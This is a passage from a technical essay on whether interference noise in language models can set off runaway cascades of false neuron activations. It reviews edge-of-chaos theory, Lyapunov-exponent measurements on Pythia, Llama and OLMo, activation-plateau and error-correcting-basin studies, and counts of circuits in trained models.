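Gibson replied that a rough early decision could still be useful. By the end of its first attention layer, the language model GPT-2 Small has a summary of about the last 50 tokens, which indicates the topic, whether the text is formal and whether it is in British English. That may be enough to rule out many circuits. Gibson compared this with mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each input. The record can also include a few unnecessary circuits, because most of the benefit comes from keeping the others off.

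Leaving out a circuit that the network needs later would be a more serious mistake, because no later layer can switch that circuit on if the record is final. Later layers could switch it on if they were able to change the record, but noise in those layers could then change the record too.

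## The case that trained networks sit near the edge of chaos

A designer can choose weights that keep noise below the thresholds, but a language model's weights come from training, so the margin between its noise and its thresholds depends on what training produces. There is a serious argument that training leaves networks close to instability. Very deep networks train best when a small difference between two signals neither shrinks nor grows from layer to layer. Researchers call the boundary between shrinking and growing the edge of chaos. If a trained network stays near this boundary, a little extra noise might start a runaway cascade.

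The first part of this argument is well supported for networks at the start of training, and some measurements on trained models fit it too. The inference from this to cascades is much weaker, because the theory describes vanishingly small differences, while a cascade can start only when noise is large enough to cross a neuron's margin.

### When a small difference grows

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, derived the boundary between order and chaos for wide networks with random weights. They followed two nearly identical inputs through the layers and calculated whether the gap between them widens.

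Let zⱼ be the total input to neuron j for the first input, and zⱼ + δⱼ its total for the second. If δⱼ is tiny, the neuron's two outputs differ by φ′(zⱼ)δⱼ, where φ′ is the slope of the neuron's function at that point. A neuron in the next layer multiplies these differences by its own random weights and adds them up. The weights have random signs, so the cross terms cancel on average and only the squares remain. If each weight has variance σ_w²/N in a layer of N neurons, the average squared difference grows at each layer by the factor

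χ = σ_w² × (mean squared slope).

The two signals become more alike with depth if χ is below 1 (the ordered phase) and move apart if χ is above 1 (the chaotic phase). The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm of the factor by which the difference itself grows per layer, which here is half the logarithm of χ.

A ReLU neuron has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. With random weights, half the neurons are on, so the mean squared slope is 1/2 and χ is σ_w²/2. The boundary is therefore at σ_w² = 2. Small departures from it matter in a deep network:

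| Weight variance (σ_w²) | χ | Squared difference after 50 layers | Difference after 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 0.077 times the original | 0.28 times the original |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2.1 | 1.05 | 11.5 times the original | 3.4 times the original |

ReLU networks are unusual because their outputs have no upper limit. Without biases, a small difference between two inputs grows by the same factor as the whole signal, so it stays the same size relative to the signal. The separation between inputs is easier to see with tanh, which maps every total to a value between −1 and 1. The signal then settles at a fixed size, usually within about four layers, while the similarity between two inputs takes about 20 layers to settle. In the chaotic phase, the distance between two inputs grows to a fixed value, however close they were at the start.

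These formulas are exact only for infinitely wide layers. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, calculated the correction for narrower ones. In a narrower network, each layer's growth factor fluctuates, and a product of fluctuating factors usually falls even if their average is 1. For example, if each layer multiplied a quantity by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, a typical run would lose 1% every two layers, while a few runs would grow enough to keep the average at 1. A tanh network with 64 neurons per layer, placed exactly on the infinite-width boundary, typically shrinks the squared difference 14-fold over a hundred layers. Keeping it constant takes slightly larger weights. By the same formula, a network with 4,096 neurons per layer would shrink it by only about 4% over a hundred layers, so the correction hardly matters at the width of a language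 model.

### Why training favours the boundary

Training adjusts a network's weights using the gradient, an error signal sent back from the output to the earlier layers. In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) showed that each layer multiplies the squared gradient by the same χ. At σ_w² = 1, a ReLU network has χ = 0.5, and after 50 layers the squared gradient is about 10⁻¹⁵ of its original size, too small to train the first layers. At σ_w² = 3, χ is 1.5, and the squared gradient grows more than 600-million-fold over the same depth.

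The forward signal sets a similar limit. In the ordered phase, differences between inputs fade over a typical depth of −1/ln χ layers, which is about 20 layers for χ = 0.95 and 100 for χ = 0.99. At χ = 1 this depth is infinite. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on two image datasets and found that training worked when the network was not much deeper than this typical depth. He initialisation, a widely used rule for ReLU networks, sets σ_w² to 2, which means many networks start exactly on the boundary.

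Caesar reports a recent test of tanh networks with 96 layers and no residual connections or normalisation. After two training passes through a set of handwritten digits, networks that started deep in the ordered phase got 11% of test images right, about the same as always guessing one digit. Networks that started in the chaotic phase got 57% right, and those that started at a well-chosen point on the boundary between the two phases got 89%. Another starting point on the boundary, where signals are so weak that the neurons are almost linear, gave 71%. With only 32 layers, the chaotic networks got 94% right and those on the boundary got 95%.

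*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) agrees with that last result. It concludes that starting at the boundary is necessary but not sufficient for a deep network to generalise as well as it could. The paper treats the boundary as an absorbing phase transition. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave, such as having no infected people left in an epidemic. Two signals that become identical are in such a state, because a network without random elements will treat them identically at every later layer. Pairs of signals reach this state in the ordered phase but stay different in the chaotic phase. Tamai and colleagues found that signals near the boundary follow the same scaling laws as other absorbing transitions in physics.

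Active circuits send noise to silent neurons at every layer, so false activations can arise in a network that has none. Such a network is not in an absorbing state. It resembles a population with no infections that infected travellers keep entering. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, has a comparable effect in the theory of Schoenholz and colleagues. Two copies of the same input diverge because different neurons are switched off for each, and even slight dropout removes the sharp boundary. The scaling laws of absorbing transitions therefore can't simply be applied to cascades.

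### Residual connections and normalisation

Language models differ from these plain stacks in two ways that affect how differences grow. The first is the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, showed that such connections replace exponential growth or decay with slower change, often a power of the depth. For example, suppose the stream grows as layers add to it, so that layer l multiplies a difference by 1 + 1/l. Fifty layers then multiply the difference by 51, whereas a constant factor of 2 per layer would multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

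Residual networks therefore stay near the boundary for a wide range of starting weights. This supports the claim that modern networks are close to the edge, but it also makes the claim less alarming. A slight change in the weights can lead to exponential growth in a plain network near the edge, but has a much milder effect in a network with residual connections.

The second difference is normalisation, which rescales the signal to a standard size. If a layer triples both the signal and a small difference in it, normalisation divides both by three. The small difference therefore ends up larger only if the layer amplifies it more than it amplifies the signal.

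Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, measured the effect in models that apply one attention layer repeatedly. They varied the step size and the size of the weights, trained the models to solve Sudoku puzzles, and calculated the Lyapunov exponents. With normalisation, the exponents clustered around zero, and only models with normalisation reached high accuracy. The largest exponent in the successful models was slightly positive, at about 0.1, which would make a small difference grow about fivefold over the 16 repetitions used in training. They saw similar exponents in image recognition and language modelling.

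They also tried to move the models away from this state. A penalty that made the signals converge more strongly lowered accuracy, while a penalty that kept the largest stretch of each weight matrix close to 1 raised accuracy. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because it suggests that strong convergence interferes with computation. But the models had no feed-forward blocks, the parts of a transformer that most resemble the ReLU layers in the theory of superposition. The models also reused the same weights at every step, while most language models have different weights in each layer.

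### Measurements on trained language models

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, followed two small language models through training, using published copies of the weights from eleven stages for Pythia-70M and six for Pythia-160M. For each layer, Farid measured how much a tiny disturbance grows in the direction where it grows most, and subtracted the growth of the signal itself. Farid also calculated the largest growth through all the layers together, without this subtraction. The figures are averages over eight prompts of 16 tokens each.

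| Measurement | Pythia-70M, before and after training | Pythia-160M, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of single layers, relative to the signal | 0.75 to 2.32 | 0.59 to 2.17 |
| Exponent of all layers together, per layer | 0.87 to about 1.1 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Alignment between layers | 0.67 to 0.36 | 0.52 to 0.22 |

In the smaller model, a typical layer stretched its most sensitive direction about twofold before training and tenfold afterwards. Total stretching across the network changed much less because the layers no longer stretched the same directions. Suppose one layer stretches horizontal differences tenfold and the next stretches vertical ones tenfold. Together they stretch no difference by more than tenfold, whereas two layers that both stretched horizontal differences would stretch them a hundredfold. The alignment figure is the logarithm of the actual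 growth divided by the logarithm of the growth with perfect alignment, so it would be 0.5 in the example and 1 for perfectly aligned layers. In the trained Pythia-160M, perfect alignment would raise the total growth from about a thousandfold to more than ten trillionfold.

Even the thousandfold figure includes the growth of the signal, which normalisation later removes. If we subtract that growth, estimated from Farid's averages, the exponent for all layers together is about 0.3 per layer in the trained Pythia-70M and 0.1 in the trained Pythia-160M. Rounding in the published figures makes each estimate uncertain by about 0.1. These values are close to Tomihari and Karakida's and are some of the best evidence that a trained language model as a whole lies near the edge of chaos. The same calculation gives about 0.3 and 0.2 before training, so the models seem to have started near the edge.

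A positive exponent of this kind doesn't prove that a network is chaotic, because Farid measured the direction that grows most, whereas χ describes a typical direction. A wide layer of random linear neurons with χ = 1 preserves the size of a typical difference but doubles a difference in its most sensitive direction. So over a few layers, the largest growth will look chaotic even in a network exactly on the boundary.

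Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, each with 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They calculated how each layer responds to tiny disturbances for 1,000 text samples. They then split each layer's average response into modes, which are patterns of disturbance that the layer stretches or shrinks as a unit, often while rotating them. In Llama's middle layers, only 17% to 30% of the modes grew.

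This doesn't make those layers stable, because modes that all shrink can combine to produce temporary growth. A layer that turns (a, b) into (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b) halves each of its modes. It still turns (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), and the disturbance would die away only after many repetitions of the layer. Fernando and Guitchounts found a lot of this growth in trained models. When they removed it from their calculation but left the modes' growth rates unchanged, the layers' total response fell by several orders of magnitude.

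They also found that sensitivity is concentrated in very few directions. Llama has 4,096 dimensions, but disturbances at the first layer reached the end through only about seven effective directions. In OLMo the number was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training produced most of the narrowing. The most stretched directions of neighbouring layers overlapped about as much as random directions would. OLMo's layers were already poorly aligned before training, whereas Farid measured a decline in alignment in Pythia, though the two used different measures of alignment.

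This concentration could either weaken or strengthen a cascade. Only about 0.2% of the squared size of a disturbance in a random direction would lie in a seven-dimensional space, so most of the disturbance would have little effect. But interference noise comes from the network's own features, and it may fall in the sensitive directions more often than random noise would. Fernando and Guitchounts calculated each response for a single token, so their results leave out disturbances that attention passes between tokens.

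In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) studied how disturbances spread between tokens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Attention and feed-forward blocks could stretch small disturbances in every layer, while normalisation and residual connections counteracted the growth. A disturbance to one token grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. They found the same pattern in a 3.8-billion-parameter model.

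The researchers then made tiny changes to the numbers that represent the prompt and let the model write, choosing the most probable token at each step. In about 90% of cases, the original and disturbed runs produced the same text at first, and the difference between their activations could shrink. At some point one token changed, and the two texts quickly diverged. This can happen whenever the top two candidates have nearly equal scores. If the scores are 5.000 and 4.999, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order, and every later token then depends on the new choice.

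Jaca and colleagues interpret this as a sign of chaos. Yet the differences grew in jumps, which a smooth exponential curve usually fitted poorly. A single Lyapunov exponent describes such a run badly, because the exponent is negative before the token changes and positive afterwards. The jump is a threshold effect, but it happens when the model selects a token, and it can occur without noise switching on silent neurons inside the network.

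Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found positive exponents in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Jones fed the probability-weighted average of all possible next tokens back as the next input, instead of a single chosen token. The models either repeated a short loop or wandered chaotically, depending on the sampling temperature and on a constant push to the activations. In the smallest model, changing how the computer grouped its calculations changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic cases, compared with 7 of 192 repeating ones. Large trained models can therefore be chaotic under some settings, but the exponents measure growth per turn of the feedback loop, so they do not show that an ordinary pass through the layers is near the edge.

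### Small differences and finite noise

Whether noise can start a cascade depends on the size of the noise and the width of the margins. The largest exponent measures neither, so even if the measurements are right and it is close to zero in a trained model, that doesn't show whether noise can start a cascade.

A network can shrink tiny differences but amplify larger ones. If every layer computes ReLU(10x − 5), an input of 0.4 becomes 0 at the first layer, but an input of 0.6 becomes 1, then 5, then 45.

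A network can also amplify small differences without a runaway cascade. If every layer computes 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.05) + 2ReLU(x − 0.1), a tiny difference between two inputs from 0 to 0.1 doubles at almost every layer, but no output exceeds 0.1, well below a margin of 0.5.

An exponent near zero can be misleading, as the hand-built network of rotation circuits shows. A slight change to an active circuit's arrow stays almost the same size at every layer, so the network's largest exponent is close to zero whether it has 100 circuits or 557, as long as the thresholds hold. By this measure, the network would sit at the edge of chaos even with too few circuits for a cascade to start. The exponent is near zero because the circuits preserve information through to the last layer, which any useful deep network has to do to some extent.

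The inactive circuits in the same network would give the opposite impression. With one circuit active and 2.4% of the neurons on, noise passing between inactive circuits shrinks to less than a quarter of its size at each layer, so χ is only 0.05, deep in the ordered phase. χ is proportional to the fraction of neurons that are on, so it would reach 1 only with about 45% of them on, or somewhat fewer because the on-indicators have doubled weights. A measurement on a quiet run would therefore give 0.05 even if the noise at many silent neurons were just short of their thresholds. χ would be much higher only after the noise had switched many of them on, when the cascade would already be under way.

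Even exactly on the boundary, large and small differences behave differently. Let ε measure how different two signals are, from 0 for identical signals to 1 for unrelated ones. For smooth functions such as tanh, Caesar gives the difference after l layers as

ε/(1 + κεl),

where κ depends on how strongly the neurons' functions curve. With κ = 0.1, a difference of 0.001 is still 0.00099 after a hundred layers, while a difference of 0.5 falls to 0.08. In this case, larger disturbances are safer than the exponent suggests. A network with thresholds can do the opposite, as the chain of ReLU(10x − 5) does, so the exponent doesn't even show in which direction it is wrong.

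The word "avalanche" is common in research on the edge of chaos and can add to the confusion. Caesar uses it for a run of layers in which the difference between two signals stays above its starting size. On the boundary, the chance that an avalanche lasts at least n layers falls only as 1/√n, so long ones are fairly common. But an avalanche in this sense can happen without any silent neuron switching on, and the difference may be tiny throughout.

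An average exponent can also hide a few dangerous inputs. Farid describes work by Ludvig Storm and colleagues, who found that sensitivity in trained image classifiers was concentrated in narrow ridges between the regions assigned to different classes. A network could therefore be very sensitive to noise on a few inputs and insensitive on nearly all the rest. For cascades, the inputs most worth testing would be those that activate unusually many circuits, and an average over eight prompts or even a thousand ordinary samples could easily miss them.

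A more informative experiment would vary the size of the initial disturbance and measure the response at a later layer. As long as no thresholds matter, doubling the disturbance should double the response. If a cascade begins above some size, the response should suddenly grow much faster than the disturbance. Jaca and colleagues measured this in the middle layers of their model and found that the response was almost exactly proportional to the disturbance, growing as its size to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. They saw no sign of a runaway over the range they tried, though rounding error hid the effect of the smallest disturbances.

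Those disturbances changed the representation of a single token, and the test doesn't show how close they came to any neuron's threshold. A stronger test would add larger disturbances directly to the activations of a middle layer, as studies of activation plateaus have done, and count how many normally silent neurons switch on in later layers.

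## The case that trained language models correct their errors

If the noise in a trained model stays well below the model's thresholds, adding a little more should have almost no effect. Several groups have tested this by changing a language model's activations partway through and measuring the effect on later layers. The response usually stays nearly flat until the change reaches a certain size, then rises steeply. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. It is the best evidence that trained models avoid runaway cascades, but the strength of that evidence depends on what causes the plateau and how much noise it takes to move the model past it.

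### A flat response and then a jump

The theory of computation in superposition predicts that a trained network should have some way of removing small errors, because interference noise would otherwise build up. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) looked for this effect in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They gave GPT-2 Small ten-token pieces of web text, took the last token's activation after the first layer, and rotated it towards random directions without changing its length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the activation by 68% of its length. When they started from artificial activations with the same average and spread as real ones, the probabilities began to change immediately.

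Part of the flatness comes from measuring change with KL divergence. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change, so even a steady response looks flat at first. But this also applies to the artificial activations, and later studies found plateaus using ordinary distances.

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the plateau was shorter in the direction of another real activation than in a random direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) traced most of this difference to a flaw in the method. Both kinds of direction involved subtracting the original activation, which has a large effect of its own. Without that subtraction, real and random directions had nearly the same effect, though the plateaus still appeared.

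In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved a model's activation in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The output stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to that of the second. Between prompts with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a steady rate. In untrained models, the output also changed at a nearly steady rate, and the jumps became sharper with more training and in larger models. Janiak and colleagues saw the same pattern in several model families but not in Gemma, although a later study found such plateaus in Gemma 2.

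In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the effect to the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus disappeared when they held the outputs of these blocks fixed, but fixing the outputs of the attention blocks made little difference. This fits the theory, because the feed-forward blocks contain the neurons with thresholds. The plateaus were flatter and the jump sharper when more layers lay between the change and the measurement. They remained in a version of the model without its usual normalisation.

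The step function in the hand-built rotation network would produce the same gradual sharpening. Readings of 0.4 and 0.6 reach 0 and 1 after three layers, while a small difference between two readings near 0, or two near 1, disappears immediately.

### Sensitivity to single features

A plateau could mean that the model ignores all small changes alike. Error correction in superposition must suppress interference noise, which spreads thinly over many features, while still letting through a real change in one feature. If the plateau comes from error correction, a change along one feature's direction should end it sooner than an equally large change split between several features.

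Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction, mainly in Gemma 2 9B. They rotated activations at layer 2, again without changing their length, and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this response passes a threshold, which they set at half the largest response that both directions in a pair could reach.

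Nobody knows a language model's true feature directions, so the researchers used candidate directions. For gender, they averaged the differences between the activations for matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They made 33 of these contrastive directions, for concepts, human languages and programming languages, and tested 318 pairs in which the two directions overlapped very little.

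For each pair, they measured the plateau-breaking angle along each direction and along mixtures of the two. Suppose we rescale the two directions so that a change of size 1 along either one ends the plateau. If a mixed change has components x and y, the plateau ends when

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1,

where p is a number fitted to the measurements. With p = 2 this is the equation of a circle, and x² + y² is the squared length of the change. Only the length matters, so a mixture ends the plateau at the same size as a change along one direction. In a whole layer, a response with p = 2 has at most as many separate axes of sensitivity as the layer has dimensions. It therefore can't favour all the features in superposition, which outnumber the dimensions.

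With p above 2, the circle bulges outwards towards a square, and a mixture has to be larger than a pure change to end the plateau. For an even mixture of n directions, the required size is n^(1/2 − 1/p):

| p | Size needed when split over 2 directions | Size needed when split over 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.15 |
| 3.4 | 1.15 | 2.58 |
| No upper limit | 1.41 | 10.00 |

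The last row describes a network in which every feature has an independent hard threshold. The last column extends the formula to a hundred directions, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only two at a time.

They compared the contrastive directions with other candidate features from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a search for directions with an unusually large effect on later layers. As controls, they used random directions, average differences between randomly paired activations, and the directions along which activations vary most (PCA directions).

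| Directions | Mean p | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.97 |

The random differences are the most demanding control because they resemble contrastive directions in every way except that they lack a shared concept. The result for contrastive directions also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, at deeper layers and with other measures of the response. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

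The preference is consistent but small. At p = 2.3, a change split evenly between two features must be about 5% larger to end the plateau than a change to one feature. This is much closer to no preference than to a separate hard threshold for each feature.

The true exponent may be higher, because the candidates only approximate the model's features. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured p in a toy network that uses 1,024 neurons to remove noise from a set of 4,096 to 16,384 known features. Its neurons apply the cube of tanh, which acts as a soft threshold by shrinking small inputs, so that 0.1 becomes about 0.001. Along the true feature directions, p was 3 to 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was 2.3 to 2.6, close to the values in language models. They don't rely much on the exact numbers, because the toy network has only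 two layers and its neurons are very different from those in language models.

A high p doesn't by itself identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, some directions found by maximising p did not otherwise behave like features.

### Basins and the barriers between them

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026), by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, including Lucius Bushnaq, who helped to build the rotation network, maps larger parts of the space around an activation. They moved an activation around a full circle centred on zero, which kept its length the same, and passed every point on the circle through a block of layers. They measured how fast the output moved as the input went round. The layers squeeze neighbouring points together where the output moves slowly and pull them apart where it moves fast. They call the slow regions basins.

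Researchers compared real-text activations with synthetic ones in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They made the synthetic activations either by sampling from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, or by shuffling each coordinate's values among real activations. Individual synthetic activations also lay in slow regions, so slowness alone did not distinguish them from real ones. The contrast between real and random activations reported for GPT-2 in 2024 therefore looks less general.

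On a circle through two real activations, there was usually a fast stretch between them, which Finlayson and colleagues call a velocity barrier, while two synthetic activations usually shared a single basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen synthetic pair 93.8% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of synthetic activation, compared with 50% for guessing. Over a single layer, the speeds of real and synthetic activations did not differ significantly, so the barriers seem to build up over several layers, like the plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

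Synthetic activations also seemed to become more natural as they passed through the model. Real activations usually grow a little in length at each layer. Synthetic ones often shrank at first, but after more layers they began to grow at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers move unusual activations into the regions where real ones lie, though a normal growth rate is only indirect evidence of where an activation is.

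In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) also report that later layers in Llama 3.1 8B weaken a disturbance. They added a vector representing a concept to one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, but did no better than chance when they added it after layer 8. They think a vector added late fades before the model has had enough layers to use it.

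However, a disturbance can fade even if no layer corrects it, because activations in the residual stream grow with depth and the disturbance becomes a smaller part of the total. If the stream grew by 5% per layer, the disturbance's share would fall to less than a quarter of its initial value after 30 layers.

### Other causes of plateaus

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise two possible explanations for plateaus, neither of which requires a threshold for each feature. Models may learn a general robustness in training that has nothing to do with superposition. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the layer, and the model may move activations that stray slightly from this surface back onto it.

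An experiment with artificial combinations of features supports these doubts. If every feature had its own threshold, any activation made from a few features should have a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) tested activations built from sparse autoencoder features. These had weaker plateaus than real activations, even when the features matched those of a real activation in how rare they were and how much their directions overlapped. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors explained little of the difference. Either the autoencoder finds the wrong features, or the model corrects errors only around certain combinations.

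Plateaus may also exist because a language model has to distinguish between meanings. This would explain why Janiak and colleagues found sharp jumps between different prompts and steady changes between similar ones. A network with a dimension for every feature would have no interference to correct, but it might still need sharp boundaries between meanings. Training matched networks with and without superposition and comparing their plateaus would test this explanation.

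The exponent p is harder to explain by general robustness, which gives no obvious reason why changes along concept directions should end a plateau sooner than changes along mixtures of those directions. The exponent supports some form of feature-specific processing, whatever the plateaus are for.

### How much extra noise a plateau allows

The width of a plateau roughly indicates how much more interference a model could tolerate. Suppose an activation is the sum of k features of strength 1, stored along random directions in d dimensions. Rotating it by 40 degrees towards a random direction reduces the read-out of each active feature to 0.77. The noise in absent features stays at about √(k/d), because rotation doesn't change the activation's length, so the noise rises by about 30% relative to the signal. Since noise grows with the square root of k, activating about 70% more features would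 have the same effect.

By this estimate, a plateau 40 degrees wide is a moderate safety margin. An input that activated twice as many features as usual would exceed it.

The margin could be wider, because real activations also share a large component across tokens. Farid found that in trained GPT-2, the average direction of a prompt's token activations accounts for about 80% of their length. If the features make up only the remainder, the same rotation raises the noise relative to the signal by about 70%, as much as roughly tripling the number of active features would.

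However, the experiments add one disturbance at one layer, usually to one token, whereas an overloaded network would add noise at every layer and to every token. The prompts were also short pieces of ordinary text, which probably do not activate unusually many circuits.

A network with a plateau can still be close to a runaway. In the minimal model of the feedback loop, small groups of false activations died out at every load below the limit. Close to the limit, the gap between the normal level of false activations and the tipping point was only about a fifth as wide as at half that load. A plateau could therefore keep narrowing but persist almost until the network failed. Measuring the plateau's width on inputs that activate more and more features would be more informative than showing that it exists.

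### What happens past the edge

Moving an activation beyond its plateau could take the model to another normal state or make its computation break down. Most of the direct evidence is for the first outcome. In experiments that move an activation from one prompt's value to another's, that outcome is partly by design, because the path ends at a real activation.

Steering experiments, which push activations along a chosen direction to change a model's behaviour, are a fairer test. Finlayson and colleagues found separate basins for refusing and complying with requests in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They asked the model why the sky is blue and moved the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused to answer, and most of its next tokens also fell in the refusal basin, although the researchers had not moved them.

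English, Chinese and Greek text also had separate basins in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used these basins to choose how hard to push an English activation to get Chinese output. When they pushed every activation with the best single strength, the model's most probable next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time on text from outside the source used for tuning. Aiming each activation at the bottom of the neighbouring basin raised this to 77.9%. The best possible strength for each activation would have given 82.4%. The 3.1-point gain from aiming at the basin is modest, but it suggests that the basins matter for the model's behaviour.

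These pushes follow meaningful directions, whereas there is no reason to expect interference noise to point towards another sensible meaning. Finlayson and colleagues also pushed in random directions, and at later layers an activation they tracked moved almost immediately into a region like those around real activations. This suggests recovery, though it doesn't show that the resulting state has the right meaning.

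*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tested models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. The difference between a model's runs on the original and reworded questions remained small when its answer stayed the same, but grew through the later layers when the answer changed. The paper calls this growth "cascading amplification". In Mistral-7B, the difference was about 1.7 times as large for changed answers as for unchanged ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as large at the last layer.

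Some of this growth follows from how the researchers sorted the cases, because a changed answer requires a large difference at the end. A move between two ordinary plateaus would produce the same pattern. Out of 60 cases per model, copying activations between the runs recovered 43 in Llama-3-8B, three in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B, so the failures may not all have the same cause.

The number of active neurons would help distinguish a runaway from a change of meaning. A runaway should leave many more neurons on after the jump than before it, while a change of meaning should replace one group of neurons with another of about the same size. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that more neurons switched at the boundary than elsewhere, but their count combined neurons that switched on with those that switched off.

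### Flat plateaus and layers that stretch

Plateaus are compatible with Farid's finding that a typical layer of the trained Pythia-70M model stretches its most sensitive direction about tenfold, because a plateau requires strong stretching somewhere. Suppose the output must change completely as the input goes from one prompt to another. If the first and last 40% of the path each produce 5% of the change, the middle 20% must produce the other 90%, so the output changes 36 times as fast there as on the plateaus.

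Shinkle and Heimersheim directly observed that the sensitivity of the feed-forward blocks peaked at the boundary between plateaus. The ridges of sensitivity in Storm and colleagues' *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (2023) fit the same pattern, and *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) reports similar ridges in networks that change their activations continuously instead of in separate layers.

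But Farid measured stretching at the activations of ordinary prompts, which should lie on plateaus, so boundaries can't be the whole explanation. The direction of the disturbance also matters. In 4,096 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has only 1/64 of its length along any one direction. If a layer stretches that direction tenfold, the stretched part is still only about 16% of the disturbance's original size, and the next layer usually stretches a different direction the most.

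A plateau is not completely flat. Giglemiani and colleagues describe it as a straight, gently sloping line before the jump, which agrees with the nearly proportional response that Jaca and colleagues measured. A Lyapunov exponent describes the slope at the activation. The width of the plateau matters more for cascades because it shows how far that slope continues.

Training seems to increase the contrast between plateaus and boundaries. Farid found that single layers were still becoming more sensitive at the end of training, although the total stretching in Pythia-70M had settled within the first 3%. Janiak and colleagues found that boundaries in OLMo 7B kept getting sharper for much of training. Both results fit a model that learns to respond more strongly to a few important differences without amplifying noise in general, but nobody has measured both in the same model.

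Flat regions also occur at extremely small scales, where they are unrelated to error correction. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input of Llama 3.1 8B by amounts close to the limit of the computer's precision. Most of these changes had no effect because rounding erased them, but a few caused sudden jumps in the output. With changes of about 10⁻¹⁰, how much a change grew hardly depended on its direction. With changes of 0.1, the model's most sensitive directions again produced the largest responses. A test of a model's noise margins therefore has to use disturbances far larger than rounding errors.

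## The case that trained networks carry too few circuits to overload

A trained model may avoid runaway cascades because it never has enough noise to start one. Linsefors and Bushnaq produced cascades by packing 557 unrelated circuits into 1,000 neurons. If training rarely packs independent computations that tightly, noise may seldom push a silent neuron past its threshold, even if the model doesn't correct its errors.

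Researchers widely assume that language models store more features than they have dimensions. It is much less clear whether these models also run more circuits than they have neurons. Cascades depend on the circuits, because an inactive feature adds no noise.

### Counting the pieces of a language model

When Linsefors and Bushnaq published the rotation network, Bushnaq also described some very early results from splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small into independent parts. These splits rarely produced more rank-one pieces than a layer has neurons. A rank-one piece, the simplest part of a weight matrix, reads one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A circuit of width d can need up to d of these pieces per layer, so there could be even fewer circuits than pieces. Bushnaq expected wider models to have more circuits per neuron but doubted that any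 real model came close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made a fuller count by splitting up all 24 weight matrices in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained the pieces so that each token would need as few as possible. The other pieces had to be removable in any combination, including combinations an adversary chose to do the most damage. The method had room for 38,912 pieces, but only 9,972 stayed in use, and an average token needed 205.

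| Layer | Pieces in use | Pieces per feed-forward neuron | Pieces needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,709 | 1.21 | 45 |
| 2 | 848 | 0.28 | 19 |
| 3 | 1,943 | 0.63 | 50 |
| 4 | 3,472 | 1.13 | 92 |

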